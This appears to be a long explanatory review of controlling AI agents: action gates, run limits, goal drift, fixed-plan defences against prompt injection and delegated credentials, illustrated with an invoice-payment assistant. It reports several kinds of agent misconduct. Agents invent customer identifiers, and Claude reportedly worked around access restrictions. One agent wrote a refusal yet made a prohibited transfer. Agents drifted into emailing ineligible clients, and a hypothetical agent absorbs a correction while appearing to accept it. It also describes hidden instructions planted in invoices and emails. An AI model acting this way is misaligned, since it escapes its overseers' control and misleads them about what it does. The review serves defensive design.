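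Sankar and colleagues also tested whether software could correct a refused call itself. A wrong detail in the call caused 252 of the refusals, and for 88 of these the software found an alternative and proved that the rules allowed it. Most of the corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The software ran after the tasks were over, so its effect on the agents is unknown.

Automatic correction requires a separate rule about which details may change. If $360 remains under the Northgate cap, software could "correct" a $640 payment to $360. This would satisfy the cap, but only someone who knows what the company owes can judge whether a partial payment is acceptable.

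### Do agents look for another way?

Dantas and colleagues review a study in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes, and note that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

That study, *The Verifier Tax* by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), supports a weaker conclusion. It tested two small open models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with the same model proposing and checking the calls. Without checks, the larger model completed 22.7% of airline tasks and 21.2% of retail tasks, none of them safely. With a check that contained the policy, it completed 23.3% and 21.5%, almost none of them safely. So the agent was already behaving unsafely before anything blocked it.

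Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one run without a check, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this. Sah and colleagues found that a model reading the text of a call struggles to tell whether an identifier came from a real record. The agents may therefore have kept using a method that the check couldn't detect, rather than finding a new one after a block. The researchers propose that the gate reject any identifier that has not appeared in an earlier tool result.

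After a refusal, the agents failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85% of cases, and looped or stalled until they ran out of turns. The paper's claim that recovery was near zero in retail is less well supported, because for the larger model it is based on three refusals for safety reasons.

If the check in this study refused three proposals in one turn, it let the last one through anyway. This happened in only 28 runs and barely affected the results, but the rule would be dangerous for a payment tool, because an agent could make a forbidden payment by proposing it repeatedly. The warnings in AgentLTL also let a proposal through, after a single refusal.

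Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides better evidence that agents go around restrictions. The company found cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and others in which it got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

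These examples don't show how often Claude respects a restriction, but they come from current models, in ordinary work as well as in tests. They also suggest that a rule should apply to what an action achieves. If the rule covers only one way of making a request, an agent that replans may make the request another way.

### Ending the run

For one kind of violation, Anthropic doesn't let the agent replan. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier looks for signs that a model is aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier finds such signs, it blocks the call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

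Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping a run in the middle of a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Suppose the assistant pays Northgate $640, the gate blocks its email telling the clerk that the invoice is paid, and the run ends. The clerk may then pay the invoice again by hand. To prevent this, the company could have the harness send the clerk a list of completed steps whenever a run ends early.

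The best response to a blocked action probably depends on why the agent proposed it. If the agent skipped a step, such as getting approval for a payment of $1,200, a refusal that explains what is missing lets it continue. If it tried to pay an account listed on a forged invoice, ending the run is safer, because the text that misled it is still in its prompt and will influence its next plan too.

### Corrections that change nothing

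People can also correct an agent in words, and the agent then has to replan. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) uses the term "correction absorption" for when an agent formally accepts a correction and then neutralises it in its next plan. For example, a clerk might tell the invoice assistant to stop paying extra for fast delivery. The assistant agrees, but when the next $640 invoice arrives, it classes the extra $40 as "handling" and pays the full amount.

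Sahoo proposes to measure this with a ratio:

correction impact = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour.

A value of 1 means the correction was fully effective, and a value near 0 means the agent absorbed it. In the Northgate example, the clerk wanted the payment to fall by $40 but it did not fall at all, so the ratio is 0. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones before anyone deploys an agent.

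Correction absorption has been proposed as a failure but not yet observed. Sahoo derives it from agents' ability to replan and illustrates it with a hypothetical mission of eight surveillance drones. A commander tells them to ignore a false target, and one drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The nearest real evidence comes from Yu, Carroll and Bentley's bank-transfer experiment, where some agents wrote a refusal but made the prohibited transfer anyway. This shows that an agent's words and actions can differ, but nobody had corrected those agents.

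The ratio is easy to calculate for a sum of money but much harder for an instruction like "be more careful with new suppliers", because someone has to decide how much change the instruction calls for. Sahoo also suggests occasionally testing agents with small, harmless corrections. An agent could pass these tests and still absorb a correction that conflicts with its goal, so the tests would be more informative if some made the task harder to complete.

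If the company can turn a correction into a rule for the gate, it does not have to rely on the agent to agree. A rule blocking any payment larger than the order would stop the $640 payment, whatever the assistant calls the extra $40.

### Who decides that the task is done?

In the loops that Bolin and Anthropic describe, the run ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. The message "Northgate invoice paid, $640" therefore ends the run whether or not any money has moved.

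A model can stop too early or too late. Some of the models that Elkoussy and Perez tested stopped before finishing the procedure, and the warnings pushed them to continue. Other agents carry on after they have everything they need.

Benchmarks avoid relying on the agent's own judgment of whether it succeeded. τ-bench, for instance, compares the final state of the shop's database with the correct state, which its designers worked out in advance. A company usually can't do that for a new task, but it can check parts of the result. Before the clerk sees the closing message, ordinary software could confirm that the payment system holds exactly one payment for this invoice, with the right amount and account. If the check fails, the software can't make the agent finish the job, but it can alert the clerk that the message is wrong.

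### Limits on steps and spending

The simplest way to stop an agent from outside is to limit how long it can run. Hou and colleagues list the limits available in common agent software, including caps on turns or retries, time limits and budgets. In OpenAI's software for building agents, for example, a run that exceeds its maximum number of turns ends with an error.

The right turn limit is hard to choose because it depends on the model and the task. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, the smaller model completed 14.7% of airline tasks within 10 turns and 28.7% within 30, so a limit of 10 would have cut off about half of its successes. The larger model gained nothing after 10 turns on the same tasks. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the larger model's limit from 15 to 30 turns increased its success rate by two percentage points, and raising it to 80 made no further difference.

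A limit also has to cover the part of the program that repeats. One of the 68 endless loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed was in the code that connects an agent to a language model in a project called bisheng. This code called the model and, if the output contained a web search request, added the request to the message history and called the model again. Only the model's output could end the loop. A limit on the agent's turns would probably not have helped, because the rest of the program treated all these repeated calls as a single call to the model.

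Such a loop can start by accident, but an outsider can also cause one. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who can't change the program but can send it documents, links or requests. For example, a document that keeps producing an error could make an agent retry indefinitely.

A spending limit that counts every call to the model catches loops that a step counter misses. But normal runs vary a lot in cost. *AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 4.17 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) for a coding task done by an agent, compared with about 3,400 for a chat about code. Repeated runs of the same task can also differ substantially. A budget low enough to stop a loop quickly may therefore stop some legitimate runs.

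The number of steps or tokens an agent uses doesn't measure how much damage it can do. An assistant could query the ledger 200 times without harm, or send three payments that nobody can recover. Sahoo proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent must pause for a person's permission once the total reaches the budget. If ledger queries scored 0, emails 0.5 and payments 1, the thirteen-step Northgate run would total 1.5. This is only a proposal, and people may find it hard to agree on the scores, as Waghmare and Sufi did when they rated the recoverability of agent tools.

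### Is another round worth it?

A limit stops an agent that has run for too long, whether or not it is still making progress. Zheng and colleagues found that the number of calls is a poor guide to progress. On one set of tasks, two existing agent systems called the model about equally often, but about 16% of the calls added little or nothing useful in one system, compared with about 50% in the other.

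AgentLoop is a layer of software that checks for progress after each round. A language model reads the user's request, the current draft of the answer and a short summary of what the tools have returned. It then reports whether the answer is complete, what is missing, and whether another tool call is needed. The software also compares neighbouring rounds to see whether anything has changed. It then chooses one of three actions:

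- If information is missing, the agent continues and may call another tool.
- If the information is there but the answer is incomplete, the agent writes the answer from what it has.
- If the answer is complete and the evidence supports it, the run ends.

Ordinary limits work worst when the agent has the information but has not used it. Suppose an agent has found the warehouse manager's message about the $40 charge but has not connected it to the invoice. It doesn't need to search the mailbox again.

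In the experiments, AgentLoop reduced total tokens by up to 88.44% and average tool calls by up to 76.85%. These are the largest reductions against any compared system, so a typical saving would be smaller. Removing the check on what the request still requires made runs longer and much less accurate, so the savings do not come only from stopping early.

AgentLoop relies on a language model to check the answer instead of on the agent's own decision to stop, but that model can also be wrong, and it receives only a summary. AgentLoop also suits questions better than actions, because a complete, supported answer finishes a question, whereas a payment must arrive exactly once. If the payment system does not respond in time and the summary contains no confirmation, AgentLoop could reasonably treat this as missing evidence and let the assistant continue. The assistant would find out what happened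 by querying the ledger, but if it requests the payment again, the company needs the gate to refuse.

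## Can control be placed on the goal and the plan?

A gate can cap each payment to Northgate at $1,000 and still let the assistant pay invoices the company does not owe. To prevent that, the company has to apply control earlier, to the assistant's goal or its plan.

### A written mandate

The clerk asked the assistant to pay Northgate's invoice if it was correct, but didn't say what counts as correct or whom to ask about a doubtful case. In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes that an accountable person settle these questions in a five-part mandate that the agent cannot create, change or withdraw. A mandate for the invoice assistant might look like this.

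| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal, and whose interest it protects | Pay suppliers what the company owes them, and nothing it does not owe. |
| Hard limits that software can check | Pay no more than $1,000 to one supplier in a day without approval. |
| Guidance for unclear cases | If an invoice and its order differ, do not rely on the supplier's word alone. |
| Expiry date | 31 December |
| Person to ask | The head of accounts |

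The agent must link each action it proposes to the mandate and to supporting evidence. Ordinary software checks the hard limits first. If the action passes, a second language model compares it with the goal and the guidance. Either check can allow the action, deny it or send it to the named person, but the second can't overturn a refusal by the first. Permission lapses if the evidence changes. If the warehouse manager wrote again to say the $40 charge was a mistake, the assistant would have to justify the payment again.

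Haryanto describes a design and reports no experiments. The hard limits work like the rules of any gate, but a model must still make the harder judgement of whether an action serves the goal.

Registering each agent's purpose is simpler. Kaptein and colleagues propose that a company record this purpose along with the agent's risk class, owner, tools and a digital fingerprint of its definition. Software recomputes the fingerprint before each task and blocks the task if someone has changed the agent's prompt without registering it again. However, it doesn't compare individual payments with the registered purpose.

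*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns each user request into a short-lived certificate that narrows the agent's tools to those that fit the request's purpose. If the clerk asks only for a list of unpaid invoices, the assistant cannot use the payment tool, even though it normally can. The certificate covers the agent's actions, but it does not prove that every later use of the data the agent reads will fit the purpose.

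### How a goal drifts through permitted steps

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant on a Friday to clear a backlog of invoices, paying those that are correct. Several don't match their orders. At first the assistant writes to the warehouse about each difference and waits. When no replies come, it starts to accept explanations from the suppliers' own emails, and by evening it pays any invoice that has an explanation attached. It has kept all three rules: no supplier receives more than $1,000, no customer data leaves, and the company has not withdrawn the assistant's authority. But its goal has changed from paying correct invoices to clearing the backlog.

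*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) calls this intent drift, and points out that an agent can breach its purpose with a tool call it has permission to make. A hidden instruction in an invoice is an attempt to cause drift, but the assistant has not drifted if it ignores the instruction.

Drift can also look like good judgement. In an example from Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, a user asks an agent for the cheapest cloud hosting provider that meets the company's requirements. During its research, the agent starts to give more weight to how quickly the company could switch, and it recommends a provider that costs 40% more. The recommendation is defensible, but it doesn't answer the user's question.

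In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) tested how much a written purpose helps. An agent at a simulated Hong Kong asset manager had to email quarterly results to clients. Of the 415 contacts in the database, 14 were eligible. A simulated manager then sent six messages complaining that there were too few recipients, but never told the agent to break a rule. In one condition, the agent's instructions required each recipient to be an existing client, be a professional investor, and have consented to marketing. In the other, they stated only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting.

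With the requirements written down, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. Without them, it did so in 13 of 15, and in the worst run it emailed 220 people. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the first condition, but that result comes from a milder test with three messages.) Each email was well written and accurate, so a person reviewing them one by one would have found nothing wrong. The agent's database searches were a better warning, because in all 30 runs it searched beyond the eligible group, even when it then decided not to email the people it found.

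Voroshilov also added controls to the vague condition. A written purpose, a restricted search tool, a log and a check before each email together prevented every ineligible contact in 15 runs. The check and the log were enough without the other two, but the agent then kept proposing emails that the check blocked. It took 38 to 51 steps instead of 19 to 25, and in two runs it emailed nobody. In this test, the check could prevent the harm by itself, and the written purpose and restricted search tool reduced wasted work.

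The evidence comes from one invented firm and almost entirely from one model. Voroshilov scored the runs alone and has a commercial interest in advising companies on AI governance. The vague condition also tests missing instructions as much as drift, because the agent could not abandon requirements that nobody had given it.

Agents can also pick up goal drift from each other. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models in a stock-trading simulation, where they mostly kept to their goal under pressure. But when they received the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted the same way. A company that hands a half-finished run to a stronger model should therefore restate the goal, and may need to leave out part of the record.

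### Four ways to control the plan

A plan is easier to check than a goal because it names particular steps. The oldest method is for a person to write the workflow in advance. The company might specify that software finds the invoice, compares it with the order, pays if the two match and otherwise asks the clerk. The model then works only within steps, for instance by reading the invoice. Forrester describes a version that allows only one payment per invoice number, however many copies of the agent are running. That would stop the assistant from paying Northgate twice. But whoever writes the workflow has to foresee every exception, and a $40 delivery charge goes to the clerk unless someone has added a branch for it.

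Alternatively, a separate system can plan while the agent only executes. The system writes a new plan for each request, so nobody has to write the workflow beforehand. It checks the plan against the company's policies and hands the agent one approved step at a time. Forrester objects that the company gives up the agent's ability to plan, which was the reason for buying it.

A third method leaves planning to the agent and checks the plan before it runs. Software converts the plan into a standard form and can then block it, send it to a person or narrow what it covers. This places control at Tallam's plan-formation point, where the whole sequence of steps is visible. The conversion is difficult because an agent can express the same plan in many ways, and the check is useful only while the agent follows the plan.

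The fourth method fixes the plan before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) combines it with the third method: software checks the plan against security policies and then prevents changes to it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, though it can change what the email says.

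### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, writes the fixed plan as a computer program. For the Northgate request, a simplified program might be:

```
invoice = search_mailbox("latest invoice from Northgate Paper")
total   = read_value(invoice, "total amount")
order   = query_ledger("open order, Northgate Paper")
if total == order.amount:
    pay(order.account, order.amount)
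    send_email(order.contact, "Your payment is on its way")
else:
    report("The invoice and the order differ")
```

The system works in four steps.

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and the list of tools, and writes the program. It never reads the invoice.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. That model returns the total, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planning model.
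4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and what the program may do with it. Before each tool call, it checks these permissions against a policy. If the program had used the account number printed on the invoice, the interpreter could refuse the payment because an outsider had supplied the number.

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to pay a different account. The instruction cannot change the list of possible actions, because the model that chose them never reads it. At most, it can make the second model return a wrong total and so determine which of the two prepared branches runs.

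Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two kinds of protection in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Fixing the program protects its control flow, meaning which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. The permissions protect its data flow, meaning the values that go into those calls and conditions. Permissions depend on each tool having a clear meaning. A policy for a payment tool can specify which accounts are acceptable, but when an agent operates a screen, the same "click" could log in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out the permissions, and found that an attacker could still mislead such an agent about which branch to take.

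### How many tasks can a fixed plan finish?

Most of the evidence on CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, which measures both usefulness and security. It has 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking settings, and combines them with attacks to make 629 test cases. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists AgentDojo's three scores: the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack, the share it completes during one, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

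*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo tasks as 77%. *Trident* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that in new runs CaMeL completed only 42% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 83% and 87% for an agent without a defence. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in those runs. The score depends on which model writes the programs and which policies apply, so no single percentage describes CaMeL. Trident's developers had a reason to prefer a low figure, but they used CaMeL's published code and CaMeL's own policies for AgentDojo.

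AgentDojo also suits fixed plans unusually well. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a task that asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file. The agent can plan to read the file and then send the money before it opens the file. *AgentDyn* counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a new plan partway through. *Trident* uses a broader criterion and counts 20 tasks that depend on data the agent reads.

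Trident's developers therefore built ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to the content of a message or file. CaMeL completed 7% of these with GPT-4.1 and 9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when there was no attack. Across all 1,215 GPT-4.1 runs, including those with attacks, CaMeL completed 116. In 574 others, its policy refused a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data, and in 377 the second model failed to extract what the program needed. Many of the failures therefore came from strict permissions and reading errors, and better policies or models might prevent some of them.

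Li and colleagues' own benchmark has 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that they found CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model. It also notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, so poorly fitting policies may have contributed to this result.

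One remedy is to have the planning model write branches in advance for everything an agent might find on a screen, including cookie banners and failed clicks, as Foerster and colleagues did. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. This is much better than stopping at the first surprise, but it works only for surprises the planner can predict.

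### When a tool result forces a new plan

Suppose a manager approves the assistant's first plan for Northgate, and the invoice then turns out to be $40 too high. If the assistant adds steps to the plan, the manager hasn't approved those steps. If it isn't allowed to add steps, it has to stop and leave the clerk to find out about the delivery charge. The manager could approve a new plan, but whereas the first plan was based only on the clerk's request, the new one would also reflect whatever the assistant has read since, including text from outsiders.

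Forbidding new plans has a drawback even when nobody is attacking. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared agents' plans before and after they explored a website. After exploration, the share of perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, but the agents completed more of their subgoals. A company that judged plans by their similarity to an expected plan would have rated the more useful plans lower.

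*IPIGuard* has the model draw a graph of the tool calls it will need, and which calls depend on the results of others, before it reads any outside data. The model can leave details such as an amount blank and fill them in later. During the run, the agent can revise the plan only by adding calls that read information without changing anything.

This would be enough for the Northgate run. The second mailbox search and the second ledger query only read data, so the assistant could add both, then fill in $640 for the payment it had already planned. If the warehouse manager's message had instead included a request to pay the courier $40 separately, the assistant could not have added that payment.

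An and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. With no new calls allowed, the agent completed 51.6% of tasks without attacks. Allowing extra read-only calls raised this to 69.1%, about the same as the 68.0% it completed with no defence. In the same test, the most effective of four attacks succeeded in 0.6% of cases, compared with 27.2% without a defence.

An attacker can still try to misuse a call that is already in the plan, for example by supplying a new account for a planned payment. When the model fills in the details of such a call, IPIGuard lets it propose a separate call for any instruction it has found in the data. IPIGuard returns a made-up result without running that separate call, so the model treats the instruction as finished and is less likely to alter the real payment.

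Read-only calls, which An and colleagues regard as safe, are safe only in their direct effects. Customer records read this way could still end up in a planned email. IPIGuard also prevents some useful work. If a user asks an agent to pay the bills on a to-do list, IPIGuard won't add the payments to the plan, and An and colleagues argue that users should avoid such requests.

### A pre-approved range

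*Trident*, from November 2026, is meant for requests of that kind. In its main example, a manager has forwarded a caterer's email, and the user asks an agent to handle the caterer's requests and pay from the team account. The email has to influence the plan, because only it contains the requests. But it may also contain a false notice that the caterer's bank details have changed.

Trident prepares rules with blanks in them before any model reads the email. A policy model receives only the user's request, the tool descriptions and the company's standing rules, and selects a template such as "one payment of at most $5,000 to an account on a vendor record". A second model reads the email and answers questions from a third model, the planner. Each answer must come from a fixed list, so the planner can learn only things like whether there is an invoice and which of three known vendors sent it.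 The planner then looks up that vendor, and ordinary software copies the account number from the company's record into the template, so the false bank details never reach the payment.

If the agent proposes a call outside the templates, such as a second payment for a damage fee, the software prompts the user to approve that exact call. If the call also breaks the standing rules, the software blocks it without prompting the user.

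*Trident* measures how much the email can influence the plan. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice between three vendors carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The company sets one budget for these answers, β, and another for signals about whether a step succeeded or failed, σ. With everything else held constant, an attacker who rewrites the email can produce at most

2^(β+σ)

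different sequences of visible steps. If the two budgets add up to 3 bits, that is eight sequences, and with budgets of zero the attacker can't change the sequence at all. The developers proved this and checked the proof by computer.

The limit is much looser at the budgets that real tasks need. Typical ReplanInject runs used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, and 24 bits allow nearly 17 million sequences. The budgets in the main experiments were too high to stop anything, so the developers credit the results to the hidden text, the policies and the user's decisions. Even one bit could be enough for an attacker if the policy permits a harmful action.

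The experiments compare these approaches on ReplanInject tasks that include attacks. FIDES labels data by its source and who may read it, and the version tested here prompts a person about any call its rules would refuse. Each cell gives the result for GPT-4.1, then for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| System | When the plan has to change | Tasks completed | Successful attacks if the user approves everything | Requests to the user per run |
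|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | The agent replans freely | 20.2%, 58.9% | 68.1%, 12.9% | None |
| CaMeL | The plan stays fixed | 9.8%, 8.8% | 0%, 0% | None |
| FIDES with approvals | A person approves calls outside the rules | 36.6%, 75.2% | 6.5%, 6.0% | 1.19, 1.46 |
| Trident | The agent replans within a range, and a person approves exceptions | 54.2%, 64.4% | 4.1%, 3.4% | 0.91, 1.18 |

The fixed plan is the most secure defence but completes the fewest tasks. Of the other two, FIDES completes more tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Trident completes more with GPT-4.1, so the better choice depends on the model. Trident costs $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with at most $0.045 for an undefended agent.

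A fourth system, Progent, comes closest to having the user approve each revision. A language model writes the agent's permissions from the user's request and rewrites them as tool results arrive. When the user approved every change, Progent completed 35.4% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 55.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across four models, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks succeeded. Some succeeded without the user being shown the attacker's action in any approval request, because an earlier change to the permissions already allowed it. Approving a revised set of permissions is therefore riskier than approving one exact payment.

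No attack on ReplanInject succeeded against Trident when a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Real users will make mistakes, so the actual attack success rate should lie between zero and the figures in the table. The developers chose older models because the newest ones resist these standard attacks even without a defence.

Trident still often fails when the content decides which actions to take. On 18 such tasks, it completed only 22% to 41% of runs with attacks, depending on the model. The developers read 48 failed runs from across the benchmark and found only one where the cause was that the planner needed text it was not allowed to read. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, which a better model might avoid. Failures on requests such as "do what this email says" are harder to fix, because the user has given the company no way to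 distinguish the caterer's instructions from an attacker's.

### Plans that agents abandon or never show

Checking a plan is of little use if the agent doesn't follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then carry them out in an ordinary agent loop that didn't enforce them. Across four benchmarks of web, coding and simulated household tasks, the agents completed all their planned steps in order in only 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. On one web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of plans with four or five steps, but only 6% of those with more than ten.

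These figures may understate the problem for a company that wants to approve plans, because Oota and colleagues allowed extra actions between the planned ones. They would have counted an assistant as faithful if it carried out its whole Northgate plan and also paid somebody else. But many departures from the plan are probably sensible reactions to what the agent found.

*From Plan to Action* (2026) found that periodically reminding an agent of its plan consistently improved performance on the coding tasks it tested. Having software control the order of steps is more reliable. When Oota and colleagues did this, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the coding tasks, so enforcing a plan does not always reduce how much work an agent finishes.

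A declared plan can also be misleading from the start. *AgenticOS* (2026) gives the example of an agent that declares its purpose as "data analysis" while its code scans the network and looks for passwords. Checking the code in advance can't completely rule this out, so *AgenticOS* proposes that high-risk agents use a restricted language that can express only the actions they have declared. Other agents face stricter monitoring, and actions with outside effects need approval.

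Some agents don't expose their plans. Forrester warns that a company using another firm's agent may receive only a description of its abilities and some claims about its behaviour, with no access to its prompts, plans or record of steps. The company could give such an agent a lower trust rating and fewer permissions, which would also encourage suppliers to make plans available. Until they do, the company can still restrict what the agent is authorised to do, whatever it plans.

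## Whose authority does the agent act under?

The invoice assistant has no authority of its own. It can query the ledger and pay suppliers only because it has credentials that the ledger and payment systems accept. The quickest way to provide those credentials is to give it the clerk's login.

### Borrowed logins

An agent that uses its user's login can do everything the user can. If the clerk can also view salaries and change suppliers' bank details, so can the assistant, even though paying an invoice requires neither. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly give agents their personal and company logins. Running an agent on an employee's computer under their account creates the same problem.

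The log becomes less useful too. It might record that the clerk paid Northgate $640 at 2:14, but not whether the clerk made the payment by hand, asked the assistant to make it, or knew nothing about it. NIST considers this especially serious for financial transactions and health information, where an organisation may have to prove who did what.

A shared login also makes it harder for the company to enforce its rules. The $1,000 limit is for the assistant, but the payment system can't apply it if the assistant's requests look the same as the clerk's. If the company blocks the login to stop the assistant from paying, it also locks out the clerk.

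NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking them to the person or system that operates it. The log could then record that the assistant made the payment on the clerk's behalf. It still wouldn't show whether the clerk wanted that particular payment, so the company should keep the original request too.

An agent with its own identity can use it for only some tools. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) chooses the authority separately for each server that provides tools. In that design, the agent runs one query with the employee's authority and uses its own identity for a company database, while a separate program sends email after approval.

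### The confused deputy

An agent's own account can have more permissions than the person using it. Suppose the company lets the assistant read the whole ledger, including salaries, and a trainee who isn't allowed to see salaries asks the assistant what the head of accounts earns. The ledger checks only the assistant's permissions, so it returns the figure.

This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority misleads a program into using its own authority for them. Tallam explains that the program has permission to act but takes its target from someone who doesn't. Any agent that works for other people could be misled this way. A tool allowlist wouldn't protect the salaries, because the assistant needs the same ledger tool for its normal work.

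The ledger could instead check both the trainee's permissions and the assistant's. Agenra, the policy language from Shivakumar and colleagues, requires every action to satisfy both the user's permissions and a separate limit for the application. If the user's permissions allow two emails and the application's limit is one, the gate blocks the second.

### Authority that can only shrink

Often there are more than two parties. A user might give a task to a planning agent, which delegates the payment to a paying agent. This line of people and agents is called a delegation chain. Under Tallam's rule, authority may only shrink along the chain, so the last agent can do only what everyone in the chain is allowed to do.

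If K₀, K₁ and K₂ are the actions that the user, the planning agent and the paying agent may take, the paying agent's effective authority is the intersection of the three:

K\* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂.

| | Read the ledger | Pay | Send email |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Up to $1,000 | Yes |
| Planning agent | Yes | Up to $1,000 | No |
| Paying agent | No | Up to $500 | Yes |
| Paying agent's effective authority | No | Up to $500 | No |

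The paying agent can't read the ledger because its own permissions don't allow it. It can't send email because the planning agent can't, even though the user and the paying agent both have that permission. The only thing it can do is pay up to $500. Adding another agent to the chain could reduce this authority but never increase it.

An agent's permissions depend on the chain of delegation as well as on the agent itself. If the user gave the task directly to the paying agent, the planning agent's restrictions would not apply, and the paying agent could send email. An agent that works for both the user and the planning agent therefore has to keep the two sets of permissions separate. Otherwise it could use the email permission from the user's task while working on the planning agent's task.

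Tallam states the rule in two ways that give different results here. Under one definition, a delegator may pass on only permissions it has. The planning agent has no email permission, so the system would reject the whole delegation, including the payment. Under the other, the system accepts the delegation and takes the intersection of permissions, as in the table. Neither definition lets the paying agent send email. The first makes the mismatch obvious, while the second allows a company to reuse an agent with standing permissions.

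Both definitions limit each agent but not their combined payments. The planning agent could let three paying agents spend up to $500 each, for a total of $1,500, which is more than the user may pay. The company therefore still needs a running total shared by all the agents.

### Credentials that expire and narrow

The payment system must be able to verify the chain, since the paying agent could otherwise claim any authority. In Tallam's design, each delegator signs a statement of who receives authority, what they may do and for how long. The paying agent can't raise its limit to $5,000 without forging the planning agent's signature. An attacker who takes over the planning agent can sign new delegations, but only within that agent's own authority.

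Tallam's design builds on macaroons, which are credentials that a holder can restrict but not widen. The restrictions are called caveats. The issuer starts with a secret key and a one-way function H, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A macaroon for the payment example would contain codes like these:

c₀ = H(secret key, "payment credential")

c₁ = H(c₀, "at most $1,000")

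c₂ = H(c₁, "at most $500")

The planning agent holds the first caveat and the code c₁. To restrict the credential, it adds the second caveat, calculates c₂, and gives the paying agent both caveats and c₂, but not c₁. The paying agent can't remove the $500 limit because it would need c₁, which it can't work out from c₂. The payment system uses the secret key to repeat the calculation, and accepts a payment only if the code is correct and the payment satisfies every caveat.

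A macaroon carries the accumulated restrictions, but Tallam also wants the system to track who delegated what to whom. A policy could then treat a payment differently if it came through a particular agent.

Macaroons are bearer credentials, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it within its limits. The same is true of API keys, which are codes that programs send to gain access to a service. NIST points out that companies often leave API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that many keys stay valid for a long time and give broad access. One remedy is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a cryptographic key so that someone who steals the token can't use it without that key.

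Another remedy is to make credentials expire quickly. Tallam requires every permission to have an expiry time and doesn't allow a delegator to extend it. If the planning agent may pay until 5:00, it can let the paying agent pay until 4:10, but not until 5:30. A long task needs repeated renewals, each of which goes into the audit record.

Tallam would also tie approval to permissions instead of particular tools. If sending anything outside the company needs approval, an agent can't avoid asking by switching from the email tool to a file-sharing tool.

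### Withdrawing authority during a run

The company's third rule forbids payments after the company has withdrawn the assistant's authority, which could happen in the middle of a run. An expiry time on the assistant's credential isn't enough to enforce this rule. If the credential lasts an hour and the company withdraws the authority five minutes after issuing it, the assistant could keep making payments for another 55 minutes. A shorter lifetime would reduce this delay, but the assistant would have to renew the credential more often.

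Tallam's chain has the same gap. It records each delegator's permissions at the time of delegation but not any later changes. If the clerk's right to pay ends at noon, a chain created at 11:55 still includes that right until the chain expires.

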